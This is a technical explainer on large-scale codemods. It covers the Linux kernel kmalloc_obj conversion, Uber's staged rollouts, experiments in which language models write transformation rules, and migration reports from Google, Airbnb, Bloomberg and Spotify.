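The second call is probably what the programmer meant, but the program may have come to depend on the first. According to Wright, Google's committee has rejected outright only changes it considered dangerous, such as this one, or of very little value, such as switching between British and American spelling. He doesn't say how many files the conversion would have changed. He also says the threshold for approval has fallen as experience has grown and costs have dropped, so a similar proposal might have a better chance now.

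An engineer could also convert only the safe cases automatically. A tool that knows the types could skip every call to an overloaded function, and a person could then examine those calls one by one.

### A kernel-wide conversion in February 2026

Linux kernel developers used a Coccinelle script to replace calls to `kmalloc`, which requests memory, with calls to `kmalloc_obj`. `kmalloc` takes a size in bytes and returns a pointer of no particular type, which C lets programmers store in almost any pointer variable. `kmalloc_obj` takes the type of object and returns a pointer to that type, so the compiler can flag a variable that doesn't match. The script skipped calls that allocate simple values such as numbers, which its author, Kees Cook, said needed careful case-by-case checking.

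Cook (2026), in *[GIT PULL] kmalloc_obj branch for v7.0-rc1*, announced a conversion of almost 20,000 calls in 8,007 files. The cover letter of an earlier version, *[PATCH v6 0/5] asdf*, estimated that the script would reduce size-based allocations from 24,515 to 7,682. Nearly a third would stay unchanged, which was harmless because the old functions still worked.

The new types exposed mismatches in existing code, and Cook fixed those he found before submitting the change. According to the merge message in the history of the Linux kernel (2026), he built the kernel for 18 processor architectures. The builds uncovered a bug in the Clang compiler, and Cook spent a morning dealing with it. Torvalds merged the conversion on 21 February.

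Two days later Guenter Roeck, another kernel developer, reported that User Mode Linux, a version of the kernel that runs as an ordinary program, no longer compiled. In one file, the script had converted two calls whose results went into variables declared as pointers to an array. The new function returned a slightly different kind of pointer, which the compiler rejected. The old code had worked because both kinds hold the same address. Cook replied within two hours that he had missed this version in his build tests, and sent a proposed fix the same day.

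Reading the script would not have revealed this fault, because the fault depended on how another line declared the variable. Cook's tests missed it because Coccinelle had edited a file that none of his builds included.

Kernel developers combine and test upcoming changes in a shared tree called linux-next before Torvalds merges them. The new functions had been in linux-next for the whole development cycle, but the conversion had not gone through the usual route. When David Laight asked whether anyone had posted it to the mailing list, Cook answered that it was too large to email and that he had put snapshots on a public server for an automatic testing service. Geert Uytterhoeven discovered edits in files he maintains and had to search for the discussion because the commits did not link to it. Cook blamed the lack of a sensible way to get tree-wide changes into linux-next first.

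Torvalds added another rewrite the same weekend to remove the option `GFP_KERNEL` from calls. Most callers pass it, so he made it the default. He wanted to do this immediately because the conversion was already changing those lines, so a second edit would cause few additional merge conflicts. For calls split over several lines he first tried Coccinelle, but it stopped halfway with an internal error that he attributed to his own script. A later Linux kernel commit, *Convert remaining multi-line kmalloc_obj/flex GFP_KERNEL uses*, finished the job and included a working script in its message. The interruption did little harm because callers no longer had to pass the option, so converted and unconverted calls could coexist.

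The conversion also made work for maintainers of older Linux versions. In July, Biggers (2026), in *[PATCH 6.12 0/7] Backport object allocation APIs and two fscrypt fixes*, proposed adding the new functions to version 6.12, as he had already done for 6.18. Bug fixes for the current kernel now use those functions, and without them the fixes do not copy cleanly into older versions.

It would be a mistake to treat two broken calls out of almost 20,000 as an error rate, because that count leaves out the mismatches Cook fixed beforehand and any faults nobody has reported. A changed allocation that compiled but misbehaved only on rare hardware could take years to find.

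### Repairing a faulty change

Before submission, an engineer can repair the script and start again. *Tips for large-scale codemods* suggests quickly removing syntax errors after a text substitution by running the language's parser over all the files, undoing the edits in those with errors, and handling them separately. For a long campaign, the guide recommends one large script that starts from the latest code, reruns each automatic step and reapplies the manual fixes, so the engineer can correct a rule without losing the hand edits. If somebody else's change conflicts at the last minute, the engineer can drop the affected files and convert them later.

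After submission, the old pattern is gone, so the engineer needs another way to find the faulty changes. A text search works if the faulty code is recognisable. For example, no valid code contains `warnings.warning(`, so searching for it would find every case. But if the codemod changed `login_form.warn` to `login_form.warning` and the object has both methods, the faulty line looks like a correct one. The engineer then has to go back through the submitted diffs, which is much easier if every commit message identifies the codemod that made the change.

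Reverting the whole change may be no easier. Each of several thousand shards needs its own revert, with new tests and approval, and an automatic revert can fail if someone has since edited the same lines. At the rate that Potvin and Levenberg reported for Google in 2014, engineers would change about 5 per cent of the files within ten working days. If those edits were spread evenly, about three quarters of the 25-file shards would contain at least one changed file. Most of the edits would be on other lines, so the reverts would usually still apply, but restoring the old versions of the changed files would erase other people's work.

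A revert also fails if the team has already deleted the old function. According to *Tips for large-scale codemods*, the engineer can revert just the faulty part as long as the old and new functions both exist.

### Staged rollout at Uber

Submitting shards slowly limits how much faulty code enters the repository. A company can also limit how quickly faulty code starts running, and Uber's *Controlling the Rollout of Large-Scale Monorepo Changes* describes a system for doing this. Uber keeps the code for thousands of services, separate programs that work together, in a few large repositories, and automatically deploys most of them after each change. A one-line edit to a shared library can therefore affect a large part of the company. In a sample of 500,000 commits to Uber's Go repository, 1.4 per cent affected more than 100 services and 0.3 per cent affected more than 1,000.

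Uber already ran tests before submission and could automatically roll back individual services. But a service with poor monitoring could keep running a bad change while other services were rolling it back. The newer system combines deployment results across services. Uber ranks its services in tiers from 0, the most critical, to 5, the least, and deploys a large-scale change to tier 5 first. Once enough of those services have deployed it successfully, the next tier may start. Uber does not publish the percentages required.

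A failure is anything that makes a service roll back, such as a program that won't start or an alert about rising memory use. If there are too many failures, the system marks the commit as faulty, notifies its author, and blocks deployment of any version that contains the commit without its fix. Since each new version includes all the earlier commits, an unfixed fault also delays unrelated work.

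Delay was the main difficulty. Uber's first settings held up the second most critical tier for at least 40 hours, and the rollout finished within the week only if the author submitted the change before 22:00 UTC on Monday. Much of the wait came from teams that allow deployments only during their business hours. Engineers built a simulator from past deployments and used it to find settings that would release every tier within 24 hours for changes submitted from Monday to Wednesday. According to Uber, the first few real rollouts matched the simulator's predictions well.

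Staged rollout works best against faults that affect many services. If a faulty edit breaks one service in 500, a lower tier of 1,000 services would produce about two failures, which may be too few to stop the rollout. The fault would then reach the critical services, though it would break few of them. A faulty line in a branch that runs once a month would probably cause no failures in 24 hours. Uber says incidents from changes of this size were infrequent but could be extremely severe. It expects fewer of them over time, but gives no counts from before or after it introduced the system.

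## Experiments with language models that write the codemod

Testers have found hundreds of bugs in refactoring engines, even though experts wrote the rules. A codemod written by a language model will have bugs too, but an engineer can test it before it changes anything, and a reviewer can read it. Since 2024 researchers have measured how good these codemods are, and one team compared them with direct edits by the same model.

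### Direct editing against a written rule

In October 2024 Cummins and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from their employer Meta, the same editing tasks in two ways. The model either rewrote each program itself or wrote a codemod, which a computer then ran on the programs. Each codemod came out of a loop:

1. The model sees three short programs before and after the edit and describes the edit in plain English.
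2. It may revise the description up to ten times, because first descriptions often left out edge cases.
3. From the description and the examples, it writes a Python function that takes a program's abstract syntax tree and returns a changed tree.
4. The computer runs this function on ten examples, including the original three.
5. If the function crashes or gives a wrong result, the model sees the error or the faulty output, explains what went wrong and tries again, up to 50 times.

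One of the tasks was to unroll loops, which means replacing a loop that runs a fixed number of times with that many copies of its contents. Llama's first codemod put the copies inside a `with` statement with no context manager, so the output wasn't valid Python. When given that output, the model identified the mistake and revised the codemod to return the copies as a plain list.

The corrected codemod is about thirty lines long, and anyone who reads it can see that it never checks whether the contents use the loop's counter. It would therefore make this edit:

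```python
for i in range(3):    # before
    total += i

total += i            # after: nothing sets i any more
total += i
total += i
```

The original adds 0, 1 and 2 to the total. The new version crashes or, worse, adds whatever value `i` already had. Codemods for this task still matched the expected output 99 per cent of the time, probably because the test programs contained few such loops, although some runs may have produced a better rule.

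The experiment had 16 tasks with 30 pairs of programs each, or 480 pairs in total. For each task, the model could learn from ten pairs, ten more stayed hidden until the final test, and in the last ten the right answer was to change nothing. Cummins and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times.

Precision was again the share of outputs that matched the expected program, and recall was the share of programs needing an edit that received one, even a wrong one. Direct editing had a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 1.00, and the codemods had 0.95 and 0.99. In other words, the model always changed a program that needed changing but often changed it wrongly, while the codemods occasionally overlooked one. The codemods were more precise on every task and had perfect scores on seven. Here is the precision on some of the tasks:

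| Task | Direct editing | Model-written codemod |
|---|---|---|
| Simplify `x + 0` to `x` | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Combine nested `if` statements | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Remove unused variables | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Unroll loops | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Swap the branches of an `if not` | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Turn a loop with a condition into a list comprehension | 0.45 | 0.73 |

Some of the gap comes from how Cummins and colleagues set up the comparison. A codemod had up to 50 attempts to get ten known examples right, while the direct edits had no comparable feedback. This advantage is partly fair, since an engineer can reuse a tested codemod but not a tested direct edit. The strict scoring is harder to defend, because the loop kept repairing a codemod until its output had the expected form, while a direct edit could lose marks for an acceptable alternative.

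The programs averaged 11 lines and came from HumanEval, a collection of small programming exercises. A codemod that handles them well may still fail when the right edit depends on a type or a caller in another file, as the right edits for hidden null checks did in Meta's Kotlin migration.

Models have also improved since 2024, so the figure of 0.60 is probably out of date for such simple edits. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that, on average, 11 per cent of the pieces of code in a coding agent's bug fix were unnecessary. The agents changed more than twice as many lines as human developers, but most of the extra edits were to tests. A mechanical edit gives a model less room to make unnecessary changes than a bug fix does, but 11 per cent is still a lot if nobody is going to read most of the edits.

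The loop seems to matter more than the size of the model, at least on easy tasks. Two much smaller versions of Llama needed more attempts but wrote codemods that worked about as well. The smaller models were worse at editing code directly.

### Rules that fit only one example

An engineer often has just one example of the edit. Allain and colleagues tested whether a model could turn a single diff into a general rule, using about 2,200 real changes from six datasets, ranging from one-line bug fixes in Java to migrations between Python libraries. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and its smaller GPT-oss-120B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, one of the small models that had done well in Meta's loop. The models wrote rules in Comby, Ast-Grep and GritQL, three languages for search-and-replace patterns that resemble Coccinelle's semantic patches. Each prompt also contained eight sample rules.

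Between 68 and 100 per cent of GPT-5.4's rules were valid, depending on the dataset and the rule language. Many of the failures were trivial, such as a comment where the language doesn't allow one. These faults do no damage because the tool doesn't run the rule.

Far fewer rules made the right edit. Allain and colleagues applied each rule to the old code and checked whether the result had the same syntax tree as the developer's version. GPT-5.4 did best on 43 misuses of data-science libraries, where 67.5 per cent of its Ast-Grep rules gave the right result. On bug fixes that affected whole Java functions, it got between 34 and 49 per cent right, depending on the rule language. Llama 3.1 8B never got above 26 per cent. It had only one attempt at each rule and no feedback in this experiment, which may explain much of the difference from Meta's results.

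These percentages appear to leave out the rules that didn't run. Three of GPT-5.4's 43 Ast-Grep rules for library misuses failed, and 67.5 per cent is exactly 27 of the remaining 40. Those 27 rules are 63 per cent of all 43.

The strict scoring probably didn't reject many good edits. For two of the datasets, Allain and colleagues could run the projects' tests on results that differed from the developer's version. In 22 of the 24 combinations of model, dataset and rule setting, fewer than 7 per cent of those results passed. The highest pass rate was 18 per cent.

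A bigger problem is that they scored each rule on the diff it came from. Here are two Ast-Grep rules that a model might write after seeing a single logger edit:

```yaml
# fits one line
rule:
  pattern: logger.warn("disk almost full")
fix: logger.warning("disk almost full")

# fits any logger warning with one argument
rule:
  pattern: logger.warn($MSG)
fix: logger.warning($MSG)
```

Both rules reproduce the example, so both would get full marks. But only the rule with `$MSG`, a placeholder that matches any argument, would be useful in the other 9,999 places.

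GPT-5.4 tended to write narrow rules. Placeholders usually made up between 3 and 13 per cent of its search patterns, compared with 7 to 20 per cent for GPT-oss-120B. A low share isn't always bad, since even the general logger rule has only one placeholder among about six symbols. But GPT-5.4's Comby rules for library migrations were among its longest, and placeholders made up only 3 per cent of their patterns. A rule like that is effectively a diff, so reading it takes as long as reading the edit itself, and the reviewer learns nothing about any other file.

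The models had little reason to generalise, because a single diff doesn't show which of its details are incidental and the scoring rewarded a literal copy. Allain and colleagues conclude that getting a general rule often depends on someone stating how general it should be. An engineer planning a migration can easily specify this, so a model may write better rules in practice than in this experiment.

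Too many placeholders can make a rule too general. For comparison, Allain and colleagues also ran anti-unification, an older algorithm that compares two pieces of code, keeps what they share and replaces the differences with placeholders. Placeholders made up as much as 62 per cent of its patterns, and many of its rules could match almost any code. It got at most 36 per cent of the edits right.

Allain and colleagues also tested reuse by running the correct rules over the rest of each dataset and counting the matches. On the one-line Java fixes, 220 of GPT-5.4's Ast-Grep rules matched at least twice and 64 matched more than 20 times, although the median rule matched only once. This is mildly encouraging, because the fixes came from many unrelated projects and some had no reason to recur. But a match is not necessarily a correct edit. In one setting, Llama 3.1 8B produced 793 rules that matched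 at least twice, far more than the stronger models, and a manual check found that many were much too general.

### Scripts from invented examples

If an engineer has no example migrations, a model can write some. Ramos, Gamboa and colleagues (2026) did this in *SPELL* for ten migrations between Python libraries. They asked a small model for 100 program ideas per migration, such as a tool that encrypts files. For each idea, the model wrote several programs using the old library, tests for those programs, and new versions using the other library.

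Ramos and colleagues kept an example only if the old and new versions passed the same tests and those tests ran at least 60 per cent of the lines in both. This left 870 examples across nine of the ten migrations. The tenth, from the data analysis library pandas to its rival polars, produced none because the model had written tests that relied on pandas.

Anti-unification then derived simple rules from each example. An agent corrected the rules and linked them into a script, for example by making the rule for a function call apply only in files where another rule had changed the import. The agent had ten rounds to run the script and the tests. A script succeeded if it removed every call to the old library and the tests still passed.

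The average success rate was 61.6 per cent, against 22.9 per cent for MELT, an earlier tool by some of the same researchers. Results varied widely between migrations. The agent succeeded on 97 per cent of examples when moving programs from `json` to `orjson`, two libraries for the same data format. It succeeded on 13 per cent when moving between two web page template libraries, mainly because the templates sit inside quoted strings, which the rewriting tool cannot edit.

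The scripts also had to work on programs other than the one they came from, so Ramos and colleagues tested them on ones that the model had written for the same idea. For 491 of these 774 programs, or 63 per cent, at least one script succeeded. More than half of these successes came from the easy `json` migration, and without it the rate drops to about 48 per cent.

Finally, they applied the scripts to 18 real projects. Ten still passed every test that had passed before, five lost between 4 and 17 per cent of their passing tests, and three lost all or nearly all of them. The worst case was pywbem, where 2,499 tests passed before the script made 16 edits and none passed afterwards. In most of the failures, the script had done only part of the migration.

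Even the successful results are somewhat weaker than they look. Ramos and colleagues chose the most suitable script for each project by hand. They also left the old library installed because a script rarely covers every use of it, so a partly migrated project could still pass its tests. Two of the ten projects that lost no passing tests had only one or two to begin with.

Nobody would overlook what happened to pywbem, but a rule that passes the tests and is still wrong would be much more dangerous. The example that Ramos and colleagues use to explain their method may contain such a rule. The example replaces Fernet, an encryption scheme in the `cryptography` library, with a basic form of AES encryption from `pycryptodome`. Fernet adds a code to the encrypted data that lets a program detect tampering, but the AES mode in the example does not. A test that encrypts a document, decrypts it and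 compares the result with the original would pass with either one.

### Agents that repair broken library updates

When a new version of a library removes a method or changes its arguments, programs that use the old form stop compiling. Reyes, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates*, asked agents to write Java codemods for 157 real updates of this kind. The agent tried to compile the broken project, then read the errors and the new version's documentation. It then wrote a codemod to edit the project's syntax trees, ran it and tried to compile again.

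Reyes and colleagues then applied the codemod to the original project without the agent, in case the agent had also fixed something directly. They tested four models, each with two Java libraries for editing syntax trees, Spoon and JavaParser.

Gemini 3.1 Pro with JavaParser did best, with a reported fix rate of 78.6 per cent. That rate covers only the 84 of 157 codemods that compiled. Of those, 66 repaired their project, so the agent solved 42 per cent of all the updates. DeepSeek-v3.2 wrote 148 codemods that compiled, but only 29 worked, and most of the others left the project still unable to compile. With GPT-5.4-mini and JavaParser, 25 of 141 codemods got the project to compile but left it failing its tests.

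Some agents imported the syntax-tree library but then made plain text substitutions, or skipped the codemod and edited the source files directly. Reyes and colleagues counted both as failures, and they account for most of Gemini's failures with JavaParser. A reviewer should therefore not trust a script just because it imports a parser.

Reyes and colleagues then looked for other open-source projects that the same updates had broken. They found enough to test 16 of Gemini's 66 working codemods, and ran those codemods unchanged. The codemods repaired 43 of the 129 projects, or a third, and seven of the 16 codemods repaired none. Codemods that simply renamed a package did much better, repairing 16 of 20 projects.

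Of the 86 failures, 72 were missed matches, where the codemod ran but found nothing to change. The agent had seen the errors from one project only, so it wrote a rule for the way that project used the library. A simplified version of one codemod shows how this can happen. It deals with SnakeYAML, a library for reading configuration files, whose `Constructor` class needs a settings object from version 2.0 onwards:

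```java
if (call.creates("Constructor") && call.arguments().isEmpty()) {
    call.addArgument("new LoaderOptions()");
}
```

The condition `isEmpty()` limits the rule to calls without arguments, so it would skip calls in another project that already pass something to `Constructor` but still need the settings object. Reyes and colleagues tried Gemini's JavaParser codemod for the same update and project on two other projects, and it repaired neither, possibly for this reason.

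The other 14 failures were wrong matches with the same cause. A codemod correctly renamed a family of Java annotations (labels that programmers attach to code) but also renamed `@Nullable`, which belongs to a different family. This caused a new compilation error in 14 of the 15 projects.

### What a reviewer can do with the script

A reviewer can read a model's codemod, rerun it and ask for a correction, as with any other script. The counter in the unrolled loop, the weaker encryption mode and the `isEmpty()` condition are all faults that a careful reader could find in a few lines. If the model had edited thousands of files directly, the reviewer would have no such lines to read. Some pipelines combine the two approaches. At Bloomberg, for example, Corchero and colleagues fill templates with data that a model has extracted from each project.

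A codemod is also easier to review if the reviewer already knows the notation. *Guided Generation of Linux Kernel Semantic Patches with Small Local Language Models* (2026) argues for having a model write semantic patches because kernel maintainers already know how to read them and apply them to the whole kernel. A Java program that calls Spoon would be harder for most reviewers to judge, even if it were the same length.

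Reading the rule helps less with missed matches, because the reviewer has to think of code that isn't in front of them. The failures that Reyes and colleagues recorded were easy to notice only because the projects didn't compile. In the logger migration, a missed call keeps working, so nobody notices it. Reviewers can find missed calls by comparing the codemod's changes with a wider search. If a text search finds 10,000 calls and the codemod changes 6,000, somebody has to explain the other 4,000. The comparison would also expose a rule that fits only its own example, since that rule would change one line.

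People also miss places that a rule should change. *Learning Syntactic Program Transformations from Examples* (2016) describes a tool, built before language models could write code, that inferred rules from developers' edits. The researchers tested it on 59 sets of repetitive edits in three open-source projects. The inferred rule made exactly the developers' edits in 38 cases and additional edits in the other 21. The researchers judged 11 of those 21 rules correct, because the developers had overlooked some places. So when a rule changes more code than the reviewer expected, the extra edits may be right, and the reviewer has to look at some of them to find out.

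None of these experiments measured how well people review a codemod. The researchers compared outputs with an expected program or ran builds and tests, mostly on small or isolated edits. There seems to be no published study that gives some reviewers a model-written codemod and others the resulting diff, then counts the faults each group finds. Researchers have run closely related comparisons that did not test reviewers. *Keeping Up with the Kernel* (2026), for example, compares direct patches, semantic patches and agents that edit files on the same Linux driver tasks. In that study, the researchers reviewed some of the results themselves, but only to check the models' work.

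*Unprecedented Code Change Automation* (Dilhara, Bellur and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to outside review. Its tool, PyCraft, has a model write variations of an example so that the inferred rule covers more code. Developers accepted 83 per cent of the 86 edits submitted to them. The edits came in 44 pull requests, about two in each, so the developers could easily read them all. Their decisions are some evidence that the edits were useful, but they had no need to judge a rule.

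The question is worth testing, because a reviewer might skim thirty unfamiliar lines of a rule as carelessly as the two-hundredth identical diff. The codemods that failed in the experiment by Cummins and colleagues would suit such a study, since many presumably passed all ten examples and still contained a fault for a reviewer to find.

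## Field reports from Google, Airbnb and Bloomberg on migrations made with language models

The experiments with model-written codemods mostly used small programs or single library updates. Companies have run much larger migrations with language models, and most of those that published reports let the model edit each file directly. They usually used a model because a script had failed or would have taken too long to write. Their reports therefore cover harder edits than the logger example, in code that the owners had to maintain afterward.

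### Google's 32-bit identifiers

Google's advertising business identifies its users, merchants and campaigns by number. It originally stored many of these identifiers as 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and expected to run out. *Accelerating code migrations with AI* (Nikolov and Taneja, 2024) gave the first account of using a model to help move them to 64 bits, which involved tens of thousands of places in thousands of files. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 39 identifiers, which three engineers migrated over twelve months. Google's earlier migration of one identifier by hand took about two years.

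Ziftci and colleagues explain the difficulty with an invented toy shop, whose Java code contains these lines in two different methods:

```java
final int toyId = toy.getToyId();
return firstBitIsOne(toy.getToyId(), 31);
```

Once `getToyId` returns a 64-bit number, the line with `int` won't compile until somebody changes it to `long`, so nobody can overlook it. The call to `firstBitIsOne` still compiles, because that method already accepts 64-bit numbers. But the first bit is now at position 63 instead of 31, so the program reads the wrong bit without reporting an error. To fix this, an engineer has to know that the 31 refers to the position of the first bit.

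The migration system runs every night. It starts from the definition of an identifier and uses Google's Kythe index to find everything that refers to it, then everything that refers to those places, and so on up to a distance of five. The engineers preferred extra places to missed ones, so they let the list run long. Beyond five steps the list grows quickly and contains little of use, but with that limit the system can still miss places. The engineers relied on the owning teams' tests, and sometimes on a slow release, to reveal these.

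Simple rules then sort the list. For example, a test that gives a toy the identifier -5 still needs a larger value, while a line that only declares a class needs no change. If the rules can't tell whether a line that uses the identifier needs an edit, the system passes it to the model. Engineers review the remaining cases and record their decisions for later runs.

The model is a version of Gemini with extra training on Google's own code. It receives a whole file, the line numbers of the suspect code and a short prompt with instructions to make the identifier a 64-bit number and to use values above ten billion in the tests. It can edit any line in the file because the search often finds the line that uses the identifier and not the earlier line that sets it.

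The system makes three attempts at each file and puts the results through six checks, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. The model returned an answer. It may fail to do so if the server is down or the file is too long.
2. The edit changed something other than spacing.
3. The new file parses, and its abstract syntax tree differs from the old one.
4. The model, when shown both versions, agrees that the change was necessary.
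5. The changed code builds.
6. The regression tests pass.

If several attempts pass, the system picks one of them at random. If none does, an engineer edits the file by hand.

Checks 2 to 4 exist because the model sometimes only reformatted a file or added a comment. They apply to the file as a whole, so a file with one correct edit and one pointless edit can pass them all. Nikolov and colleagues, who reported on the same migration earlier in 2025, suggest comparing the syntax trees before and after to find methods that the model should have left alone. The forgotten 31 would pass the build. It would fail the tests only if a test used an identifier large enough to expose it, which is presumably one reason the prompt includes an instruction to use large values.

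The three engineers submitted 595 changes:

| Who wrote the change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 214 | 36% |
| The model, then people edited it | 229 | 38% |
| People alone | 152 | 26% |

People therefore altered 229 of the 443 changes that the model wrote, or just over half. A change often contains several files, and one small improvement puts the whole change in the middle row, so this doesn't mean that half were faulty. Ziftci and colleagues don't break the alterations down by reason, but Nikolov and colleagues report that in most cases engineers had to revert at least some of the model's edits because they were wrong or unnecessary.

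One of the engineers looked through every change, made any corrections and sent it to the owners of the code, who had to approve it. The 595 changes went to 306 reviewers in 149 teams, across 37 offices and 12 time zones, so each reviewer had only about two to read on average. The published counts for each identifier add up to about 2,100 edited files, or between three and four per change, which is few enough for a person to read properly. This was ordinary code review with an extra reader, and it worked because the migration produced about twelve changes a week, while Rosie commits thousands a day.

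A sampling audit would have rejected the model's raw output. In a random sample of thirty model-written changes, about fifteen would have been changes that people later altered. Even if only a third of those contained a real fault, the auditor would have found five and could not have accepted the changes outside the sample unread. A global approver with a pattern filter would have done no better, because the model could edit any line in the file, which made its edits hard to predict.

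The engineers kept the same version of the model throughout and set its temperature to zero, but the same input still produced different diffs on different runs. They had mixed feelings about this because rerunning a failed file sometimes produced a good edit, which never happens with a codemod, but they couldn't tell how many retries to allow before making the change themselves.

People wrote 152 of the changes without the model, for several reasons. Some files were too long for the model. It was also weak in the programming language Dart, and some of its edits were irrelevant. In other cases the model's edit may have been fine, but the file failed the last check because a test was already failing or because the expected output could only be updated with a special tool. A count of such failures therefore reflects the state of Google's tests as much as the model's ability.

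### Airbnb's test files

Airbnb, the accommodation company, used a model to rewrite nearly 3,500 test files. Covey-Brandt, in *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs*, reports that the company's engineers expected to need a year and a half by hand and finished in six weeks. The files tested components of Airbnb's website, such as buttons and forms, with a library called Enzyme, and the company wanted to move them to React Testing Library. Enzyme lets a test look inside a component, whereas a test in the newer library normally checks what appears on the page:

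```javascript
// Enzyme
const wrapper = shallow(<Counter />);
wrapper.find('button').simulate('click');
expect(wrapper.state('count')).toBe(1);

// React Testing Library
render(<Counter />);
fireEvent.click(screen.getByRole('button'));
screen.getByText('Count: 1');    // fails if the text is missing
```

Writing the last line requires knowing that the component displays its count as "Count: 1". The old test doesn't contain this text, so a codemod that reads only the test file could not produce that line. The model could, because its prompt included the component's source code.

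The model rewrote each test file for the new library, then one program ran the test and others checked its style and types. A file moved to the next step only after passing the current one. If it failed, the model received the error messages and the latest version of the file and tried again, up to a set limit. Covey-Brandt found such retries more effective than rewording the prompt. Many simple and moderately complex files passed within ten attempts.

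Harder files needed more information in the prompt. By the end, prompts contained 40,000 to 100,000 tokens and drew on as many as 50 related files, including good tests from the same project. Choosing the right files mattered more than the wording of the instructions.

The first full run took four hours and completed 75 per cent of the files. For the remaining 900 or so, the engineers followed a routine they called "sample, tune, sweep". They looked for a common failure, picked five to ten files that showed it, changed the prompt or the scripts until those files passed, then reran all the unfinished files. After four days they had completed 97 per cent. Just under 100 files remained, which had failed between 50 and 100 times. The engineers finished these by hand in about a week, starting from the model's failed versions.

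The routine resembles repairing a codemod, where the author corrects a rule and reruns it, but Airbnb reran the prompt only on files that had failed. The finished files therefore came from many versions of the prompt, and a correction made on the fourth day did not fix a file that had passed on the first day with an undetected fault.

Retrying can also let more wrong changes through. Suppose that on a hard file each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of being right and a 2 per cent chance of being wrong in a way that the checks miss, so that 4 per cent of attempts pass. After 50 independent attempts, about 87 per cent of such files will have passed, and half of those will be wrong. Airbnb's attempts weren't independent, because each one built on the errors of the last, and the real chances are unknown. But a file that passed on the fiftieth attempt deserves a closer look than one that passed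 immediately, so reviewers would benefit from seeing the number of attempts.

Covey-Brandt says the migration kept the intent of the original tests and the overall code coverage (the share of the code that the tests run). He doesn't say how anyone checked the intent or who reviewed the files. Because the model rewrote the tests themselves, a passing test also proves less than usual. His account is good evidence that a model can turn thousands of old tests into new ones that run, but weak evidence that the new ones would catch the same bugs.

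### Bloomberg's two campaigns

Bloomberg, the financial data company, keeps its code in thousands of repositories, each with its own owners. Some improvements are worth making but never urgent enough for those owners to do themselves. Corchero and colleagues ran two campaigns, each using a model differently, to find out whether such migrations become practical when the model does most of the work.

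Both campaigns went through the same five stages. A program first classified each repository and collected facts about it, then inserted those facts into a prompt template. The model did its part of the migration. Another program checked the result and returned any errors to the model up to three times. Finally, the model wrote the pull request description, including any remaining warnings. The central team checked the pull requests in batches for obvious mistakes before passing them to the owners.

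The campaign to move C++ projects to the CMake build system had about 6,700 candidate repositories. In this campaign the model only lists the contents of the old build file, for example like this:

```json
{"name": "quotes",
 "sources": ["quote.cpp", "feed.cpp"],
 "libraries": ["pricing"]}
```

A template turns the list into the new build file:

```cmake
add_library(quotes quote.cpp feed.cpp)
target_link_libraries(quotes PRIVATE pricing)
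```

The engineers can fix a template bug once, and the fix applies to every repository. The model can misread repositories in different ways, but the resulting errors are limited to wrong or missing entries in a short list. If the model left out `feed.cpp`, for instance, the build or the unit tests would probably fail before anyone opened a pull request.

The Python packaging campaign had about 1,900 candidates and was much more demanding for the model. The repositories ranged from single scripts to mixtures of Python and C++, so the model edited the files itself. Corchero and colleagues sorted the tasks into 18 categories but wrote special prompts and checks for only three, which covered 337 tasks. The other repositories got a general prompt, and their pull requests were labeled as a starting point. On average the model took 48 seconds for a C++ project and more than seven minutes for a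 Python one.

After a Python migration, seven rules check for mistakes that the team had often seen before, such as leftover settings. The pipeline also runs command-line programs with `--help` before and after the migration and compares the results. That option normally prints the instructions and exits, so most of the program never runs, and a wrongly chosen package may go unnoticed until the owner uses the program.

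Corchero and colleagues counted the pull requests created by the end of April 2026 and recorded what had happened to them by the end of June:

| | C++ (model fills in a list) | Python (model writes the migration) |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 698 (34.2%) | 31 (10.5%) |
| Rejected | 165 (8.1%) | 64 (21.8%) |
| No decision | 1,176 (57.7%) | 199 (67.7%) |

Most owners made no decision on their pull requests, so these merge rates understate how often the owners who did respond accepted the changes. Among the pull requests that received a decision, owners merged 81 per cent of those in C++ and 33 per cent of those in Python. Merges of C++ changes were still rising steadily two months after the last pull request, so the final share merged will be higher.

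Rejection doesn't always mean the change was bad. The 64 rejected Python pull requests were spread across 51 repositories, and the owners of 34 later did the migration themselves, 14 of them reusing most of the model's work. Some developers had closed the original pull request only because they weren't allowed to push corrections to it. One of them found it very useful but reported that "one of the changes broke some unit tests", which the pipeline could have discovered by running the project's tests first.

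Corchero and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the campaigns to how early the pipeline can catch a mistake. The owner of a C++ project receives a change that already builds and passes its unit tests. The owner of a Python program has to deploy it to find out whether it works, and bears the risk if it doesn't. That is a convincing explanation, but the comparison can't confirm it, and they are open about the reasons:

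- The C++ projects were much more alike, so a fix for one usually helped with others.
- The C++ campaign started earlier.
- Owners may consider a change to the build system less risky.
- A part-time engineer helped with reviews in the C++ campaign.
- Prompts, checks and models all changed while the campaigns were running, often at the same time.

The campaigns also relied mainly on different models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for C++ and Claude Opus 4.6 for Python, so the difference between 34.2 and 10.5 per cent doesn't measure the advantage of templates over direct model edits. The uniform format that made templates possible for C++ would also have made those projects easier to migrate by almost any method.

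The figures do support the narrower conclusion that the pipeline produced changes much faster than owners could handle them. Generating better changes would have done little for the 1,375 pull requests that nobody decided on. Neither migration had a deadline, and the owners did the reviewing while the benefit went mostly to the company as a whole. A global approver would have removed the wait for owners' approval, but Bloomberg's owners also had to test and deploy the Python changes, which the approver could not easily have done for them.

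### Models that check other models' edits

Corchero and colleagues' rule was to expand the model's role in generating changes but not in verifying them. As the models improved, the team replaced some of the programs that prepared information for them with longer reference documents. It added automatic checks but never removed one or handed one to the model, because a fault that slips past a check could damage hundreds of repositories.

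Spotify does use a model as a check. It had long sent scripted changes to thousands of software components, and since mid-2024 about half of its merged pull requests have come from this automation. Complicated edits were still hard to script. One script that updates a program's libraries had grown to more than 20,000 lines to handle special cases. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) describes how engineers replaced such scripts with an agent that follows a prompt and kept the rest of the system, including pull request review. By March 2026 the company was merging 1,000 of the agent's pull requests every ten days, according to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026).

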